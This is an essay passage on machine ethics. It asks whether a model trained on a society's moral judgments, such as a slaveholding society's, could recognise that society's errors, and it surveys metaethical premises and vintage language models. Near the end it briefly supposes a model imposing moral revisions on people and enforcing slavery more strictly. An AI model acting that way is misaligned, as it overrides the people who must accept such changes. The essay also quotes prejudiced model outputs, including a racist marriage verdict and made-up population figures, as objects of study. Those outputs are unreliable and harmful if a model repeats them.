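Suppose two models disagree about whether surgeons should divide a donated kidney between two patients. If a tester changes the patients' names and one model changes its verdict, the tester has reason to distrust that model's answer, even though nobody knows whether dividing the kidney is right. The tester could also distrust a verdict if removing the model's stated reasons didn't change it, if the reasoning ignored how long each patient would live, or if the verdict stayed the same when one patient no longer needed a kidney.

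If both verdicts pass the tests, the tests can't be used to choose between them. They would show that each model responds to relevant facts, can defend its answer and doesn't rely on any shortcut the tester looked for. This comes close to what Snoswell and colleagues mean by reasonable. An ethics committee could then treat the two answers as serious proposals and compare the arguments for them. It would have less reason to do so if the models had only been shown to agree with people about ordinary transplants.

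All four kinds of test still depend on human judgment. People decide which details are relevant, write the experts' lists, settle the answers to the adversarial cases and rate the advice, so an error they all share can get through every test. In a society that took a husband's authority for granted, a model that let husbands decide on their wives' treatment could have passed all four. Testers would have labelled a patient's sex as relevant, experts would have listed the husband's wishes among the considerations, and readers would have approved of the advice.

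## Can a model of current morality say that current morality is wrong?

If every tester shares a moral error, a model can repeat the error and still pass the tests. Suppose most free people in a society consider slavery permissible, and a builder trains a model on many of their moral judgments. The model matches those judgments almost perfectly, even on held-out cases. When someone asks whether one person may own another, it returns "permissible", which is the right output by the standard of fidelity.

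Almost everyone now agrees that slavery is wrong, so we can test methods of correction on a model of a slaveholding society's morality. A method that would have left the model's approval of slavery unchanged may also miss our own society's mistakes. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that current training methods copy the moral blind spots of the people who supply the data, and that widely used models may then entrench those blind spots.

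### Models that learned from old texts

Researchers have built rough versions of such a model. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model trained on English texts published before 1931. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had talkie complete sentences about moral questions and give reasons. It completed a sentence about marriage between people of different races with "unsuccessful", and the reason it gave was that "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

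Talkie is an imperfect record of 1930. Its training data contains some later facts, and its builders used modern Claude models to train it for conversation. According to Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, it may name either Herbert Hoover or James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, as the current president. Yakura and colleagues warn that Talkie's answers don't establish what people of the period believed. Still, its answers show that a model can learn both a prejudice and a reason for it from old texts.

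### Contradictions among accepted principles

A slaveholding society may accept principles that conflict with slavery. The American Declaration of Independence states that all men are created equal, and the essays in AEI's *Slavery Equality and the American Revolution* (2025) consider the tension between its principles and the nation's practice. A model that compares its principles with its verdicts could detect that these statements can't all be true:

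- all people have an equal right to liberty
- enslaved people are people
- slavery is permissible

When moral judgments in its data conflict, a model has to drop some of them, and a program that drops as few as possible will probably drop the wrong ones. Suppose the data include a principle of equality and 50 judgments that take slavery for granted, such as that an owner may sell a slave or that a neighbour should return a runaway. If each counts equally, the program will drop the principle, because that removes one item instead of 50. It will drop the judgments that accept slavery only if the builder gives the principle more weight than all 50 together.

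The society can also reinterpret the principle, for example by reading "all men" as "all free men". A scholar argues in a Stanford News interview (2020) that Americans came to understand the phrase differently in the decades after the Declaration.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan offers a way to rule out convenient exceptions. In an example that Zhao quotes, a slaveholder discovers that his intuitions about when he must help someone being whipped depend on the victim's skin colour. Kagan argues that finding this distinction isn't enough to justify it, because a more general distinction must explain why skin colour matters. If none does, the distinction is "dangling" and we should reject it.

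A model could apply this ban, but the ban would remove much more than racial distinctions. Zhao points out that most people, even on reflection, accept a basic difference between friends and strangers, and between drowning someone and letting them drown. Explanations also have to stop somewhere, so every theory contains at least one dangling distinction. A slaveholder can insist that his own distinction needs no explanation, or explain it with a false belief about the people he enslaves.

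### False beliefs about the facts

Many defenders of slavery claimed that enslaved people could not govern themselves. If a society permits slavery only for people who really cannot, its practice violates its own principle, because the claim is false. A model that predicts what people would judge if they had accurate information could then return "wrong", even though nearly everyone in its data said "permissible".

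The source of the accurate information matters, because a model that learned its facts and its morals from the same texts may have absorbed the same prejudice in both. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models that learned from Polish texts written before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one model continued in the style of a population report and made up the numbers. It gave 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines away, 82,000 in the whole province. This is one sample, and the prompt named the topic, but it shows that a model can present prejudice as statistics. These figures are easy to recognize as false because they contradict each other, but a consistent set would be harder to detect.

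Talkie's reason for its verdict on marriage is also a factual claim, and researchers could check it by surveying couples. But in a society that persecutes mixed couples, many of them may be unhappy, and the survey might then seem to support the prejudice that caused their unhappiness.

Some defences of slavery don't depend on false beliefs. A society might hold that victors may enslave anyone they capture in war, however capable the captives are. No new fact about the captives would refute this principle.

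### People whose judgments are missing

The imaginary builder asked only free people. Historical texts have a similar gap. Several American states banned teaching enslaved people to read, and most surviving writing about slavery is by people who were not enslaved. *Chronologic* (2026) describes the written record in general as a biased sample of past behaviour.

Adding the judgments of people the model left out helps, but may not be enough. Suppose 60 of every 100 people are free, and 54 of those 60 approve of slavery. A model based only on free people would show 90% approval. If all 40 enslaved people disapprove, approval in the whole population is 54%, still a majority. If 40 people were free and 60 enslaved, with the same approval rates in each group, overall approval would be 36%. Counting everyone equally therefore makes the verdict depend on the share of people who are enslaved, which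 seems irrelevant to whether slavery is wrong.

The builder could give more weight to the people who bear the harm, or let them veto a practice. But this is a moral choice, and so is asking enslaved people at all. The slaveholders would reject both choices. Other practices affect animals or people not yet born, who can't give a judgment.

Free people sometimes dissent too. Teaching American History's *February 26. Final Reading Packet* (2025) reprints a passage in which Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves, says that people find it hard to judge their own nation's customs because habit has made them familiar. He then describes dealings between master and slave as "a perpetual exercise of the most boisterous passions". Averaging people's views would hide this kind of dissent. A model that kept track of minority views could point it out, but would still need a reason to side with the minority.

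### When the prejudices are consistent

Now suppose the society's members believe that only citizens have a right to liberty, that captives and their children can never be citizens, and that only citizens' judgments count. Suppose also that they have no relevant false beliefs. Their views are repugnant but consistent, like those of the man who thinks husbands should rule their wives, so a model can't conclude that slavery is wrong by checking these views against one another.

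Real slaveholding societies were less consistent, so a model of their morality could have found something to correct. Whether it corrected their acceptance of slavery would have depended on their other beliefs.

A model could also look at how judgments change over time. Qiu and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st and measured each version's values on 19 scales. They then compared ways of anticipating later values, one that follows the latest data and others that extend the trend. For example, if approval of a practice has fallen from 80% to 60%, extending the trend in a straight line gives 40% next.

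Neither extending the trend nor following the latest data was consistently better. On the forecasting test, the best score for extending the trend was 29.5 with one training method, against 23.3 for following the latest data. With another, the scores were 31.3 and 31.7. The researchers call these results exploratory and acknowledge that their historical models only partly reflect how values changed.

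Even a perfect forecast would not show that the later values are better. The scholar interviewed by Stanford News considers the real tragedy of American constitutional history to be the failure of Reconstruction and the racial segregation that followed in the late 19th century. A model that extended the trend of those years might have correctly predicted more segregation.

### From "is" to "ought"

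All these methods start from facts, mostly about what people think, used to think or will think. Philosophers, often citing David Hume, hold that facts alone never imply that anyone *ought* to do anything. Kim and colleagues apply this to machines, using the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon produced racist messages. People's racist behaviour doesn't imply that they ought to behave that way, so a program that learns to copy them has not learned what it ought to do.

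"Most people judge slavery wrong" doesn't imply that slavery is wrong, even though it is, just as "most people judge slavery permissible" doesn't imply that it is permissible. A single word can distinguish a descriptive claim from a moral one. For example, Delphi made fewer errors about people's rights when the statements contained "should".

We need a further premise to infer what values machines ought to have from what values we have. Kim and colleagues consider "machines ought to have our values no matter what". This premise makes the inference valid, but it needs its own justification and leads to the wrong verdict in the slaveholding society. Three other premises work better.

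| Premise | What the model's verdict on a new case is | When it condemns slavery in the consistent society |
|---|---|---|
| Considered judgments are evidence of moral truth | An estimate of what is right | If we have reason to distrust the slaveholders' judgments |
| Right is what an ideal observer, or a better-informed version of us, would approve | A prediction of that approval | If the idealisation removes the slaveholders' bias |
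| Morality is an agreement among people | A proposal for people to accept or reject | If enslaved people are parties to the agreement |

### Judgments as evidence of moral truth

The first premise assumes moral realism. Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, compare a realist's ideal machine to a microscope, because it could reveal moral facts that people have missed. Anti-realists deny that such facts exist, but they can still build a machine that predicts human judgments, including mistaken or biased ones, much as a forecasting model predicts the weather.

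Judgments are evidence of moral truth only to the extent that people would judge differently if the truth were different. Suppose 90% of slaveholders would call slavery permissible if it were permissible, and 80% would still do so if it were wrong, because they profit from it. One slaveholder's approval then favours "permissible" by only 9 to 8. If both figures were 90%, approval would be no evidence, however many slaveholders agreed.

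A realist can therefore discount a set of judgments even if they are perfectly consistent. But someone has to estimate how much self-interest affects those judgments, and people who profit from slavery are unlikely to do this fairly. The reliability of judgments also matters in any new case. If a model recommends dividing a kidney between two patients, that recommendation is only as reliable as the judgments the model learned from, and people may judge unfamiliar cases less reliably than ordinary ones.

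Frank and Klincewicz also ask how anyone could tell whether a moral microscope works. People can check its answers only against their other values, principles and judgments. A slaveholder who checked a correct verdict about slavery this way might conclude that the microscope was broken.

### What an ideal observer would approve

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that a moral statement is a claim about how an ideal observer would react. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, list the features of this observer, who:

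- knows every non-moral fact
- can imagine and use all those facts at once
- has no personal stake
- is not swayed by emotion
- is consistent
- is otherwise a normal person

Such an observer would probably condemn slavery, since they could vividly imagine being enslaved and would gain nothing from the practice. But the last condition, that the observer be normal, is a problem because someone normal by the standards of a slaveholding society may think that captives don't matter. If "normal" means something better than that, the builder has to define it, which requires a moral judgment.

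Giubilini and Savulescu want software to play a similar role, but with principles that come from the user. Their advisor could tell someone who cares about animal welfare which restaurant best fits that commitment. Its advice takes the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", so it would also help a slaveholder apply his principles more consistently.

Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that moral experts exclude the worst advice by building filters into the advisor, such as a rule against advising anyone to kill or steal. They accept that the filters will be wrong in rare cases. But in a slaveholding society, the experts might be slaveholders, and the law would treat enslaved people as property. A filter against stealing could then stop the advisor from telling anyone to help an enslaved person escape.

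Muehlhauser and Helm instead recommend idealising people's own values, by asking what people would value if they knew more and had more of the desires they want to have. For example, a sociopath who reads about altruism may wish that he wanted to help others. They think this approach could allow moral progress, whereas a machine that used today's values would keep those values from changing. For a new case, the model would predict what people would approve of if their values were idealised in this way. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose experiments with better-informed participants, which could test part of this prediction.

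But people's wishes about their own desires can also be bad. A slaveholder might wish that his slaves' suffering troubled him less, and granting the wish would make him worse. Muehlhauser and Helm leave open whose values to start from, which procedure to use, and how far different people's values would converge.

### Morality as an agreement

The third premise is that moral rules depend on people's acceptance. The philosopher Gerald Gaus holds that a moral claim has authority over someone only if she has sufficient reason to accept it. T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

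If morality depends on actual agreement, a model can't extend it to a new case by predicting what people would agree to. It could draft a rule for allocating kidneys and predict who would object, but the rule would have no authority until people accepted it. A model could do more under Scanlon's version, because it could help work out which objections are reasonable.

Slavery fails both Gaus's and Scanlon's tests if enslaved people count as parties, because they have every reason to reject it, but it may pass if only citizens count. Agreement among the parties can't settle who counts, because we have to know who the parties are before we can tell whether they agree.

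Giubilini and Savulescu note that someone who sees morality as an agreement can still think some agreements are better than others. But comparing them requires a standard, and a model trained on one society's agreement may not contain one.

### Does radical revision presuppose realism?

Abolishing slavery meant overturning many accepted judgments at once. Zhao asks what could justify such a change, in which people reject large parts of ordinary morality for a simpler and deeper theory. His answer depends on probability. Suppose there are ten possible duties, and each is either real or not, independently of the others. This allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, only one of which matches the duties we recognise. If instead a single feature, such as causing suffering, explains every duty, and there are 20 candidates for that feature, only 20 combinations are possible.

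If all the combinations are equally likely under each theory, the single-feature theory makes the duties we recognise about 51 times as probable (1,024 ÷ 20). An advantage like this can outweigh some conflicts with our judgments, as in Hanson's argument for simpler principles.

The calculation shows which theory is more likely to be true, so people who don't believe in moral truths can't use it. Zhao thinks their other reasons for radical revision are weak. One is convenience, but a simple theory such as utilitarianism can be hard to apply, while most people judge everyday cases without effort. Another is a personal taste for order, which gives nobody else a reason to accept the theory. Zhao thinks condemning people for breaking rules that rest on one's own taste is as self-assertive as insisting on watching a film when everyone else in the group wants to go to the park.

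Zhao concludes that without realism, moral philosophy may have to leave most of common morality alone. People could still fix troublesome inconsistencies and drop distinctions they reject on reflection. These changes might be enough to condemn slavery where people already felt uneasy about it, but not where they were comfortable with it.

The best reply comes from quasi-realists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard. They think moral claims express attitudes, but we can still call them true, because "it is true that slavery is wrong" means no more than "slavery is wrong". If people can be more or less confident in such claims, quasi-realists can use Zhao's calculation too.

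Zhao doubts that they can. The strength of a person's disapproval seems to reflect how wrong they think an act is, rather than how sure they are. The philosopher Nicholas Makins suggests that confidence might correspond to a lack of ambivalence. Zhao replies that nobody has shown why ambivalence should follow the laws of probability, though he doesn't claim to have ruled this out.

Quasi-realists could also do without probabilities, because people have attitudes towards their own ways of judging. Someone who disapproves of ignoring victims has a reason to reconsider every judgment they made by ignoring them, which in a slaveholding society could be a great many. This would justify extensive revision without appealing to simplicity, but it gives people who don't mind ignoring victims no reason to revise their judgments.

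### Who may accept a revision?

One cautious design lets a model propose revisions that people then accept or reject. The model could flag conflicts between principles, factual claims that look false, or data that leave out the people most affected. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes a similar view among scholars that an artificial advisor should encourage reflection instead of acting as an authority.

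Giubilini and Savulescu expect surprising advice to be useful in this way. A user who wants to do as much good as possible might learn that this means giving half his income to charity. He could accept the advice, decide to give a third, or conclude that his principle is too demanding.

Each of the three premises gives a reason for this design. If there are moral truths, people can catch some of the model's mistakes about them. If the right action is what better-informed people would approve of, the reactions of people who have studied a proposal are evidence about whether it is right. If morality is an agreement, revising it requires people's consent.

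The main objection is that people may reject a correct revision, as the free citizens of a slaveholding society would probably have rejected abolition. Suppose a model proposes 100 revisions, of which 80 are correct, and people accept 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the mistaken ones. They adopt 24 correct revisions and two mistaken ones. About 92% of the adopted revisions are correct, compared with 80% of those proposed, but people have rejected 56 correct ones. If they mostly reject revisions that would disadvantage powerful people, those 56 may include the most important.

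If the model could impose its revisions, the 80 correct ones and the 20 mistakes would all take effect. In practice, nobody could confirm these numbers without already knowing which revisions were correct. If a slaveholding society gave its model this power, the model might also enforce slavery more strictly, since most of the judgments it learned from supported slavery.

It may be better to change who decides and how they decide. Enslaved people could vote on proposals that affect them. The process could require people who would lose from a revision to explain their objections, and others could check the facts they cite. The model could keep a record of rejected proposals for later generations to reconsider. However, slaveholders would have to agree to most of these changes, and they might refuse.

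Acceptance also means less if the model persuaded people into it. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that an ideal advisor might even try to persuade.

An experiment by Yakura and colleagues gives a small indication of how people respond to unfamiliar moral views. They randomly assigned 240 people in Britain and the United States to talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral verdicts. Before and after, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people today and people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The average rating for people a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. Neither group significantly changed its rating of people today. The talkie group reported more new insight into their own values and the past, but the ratings were too general to show whether anyone had come to doubt a particular practice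 of their own time.
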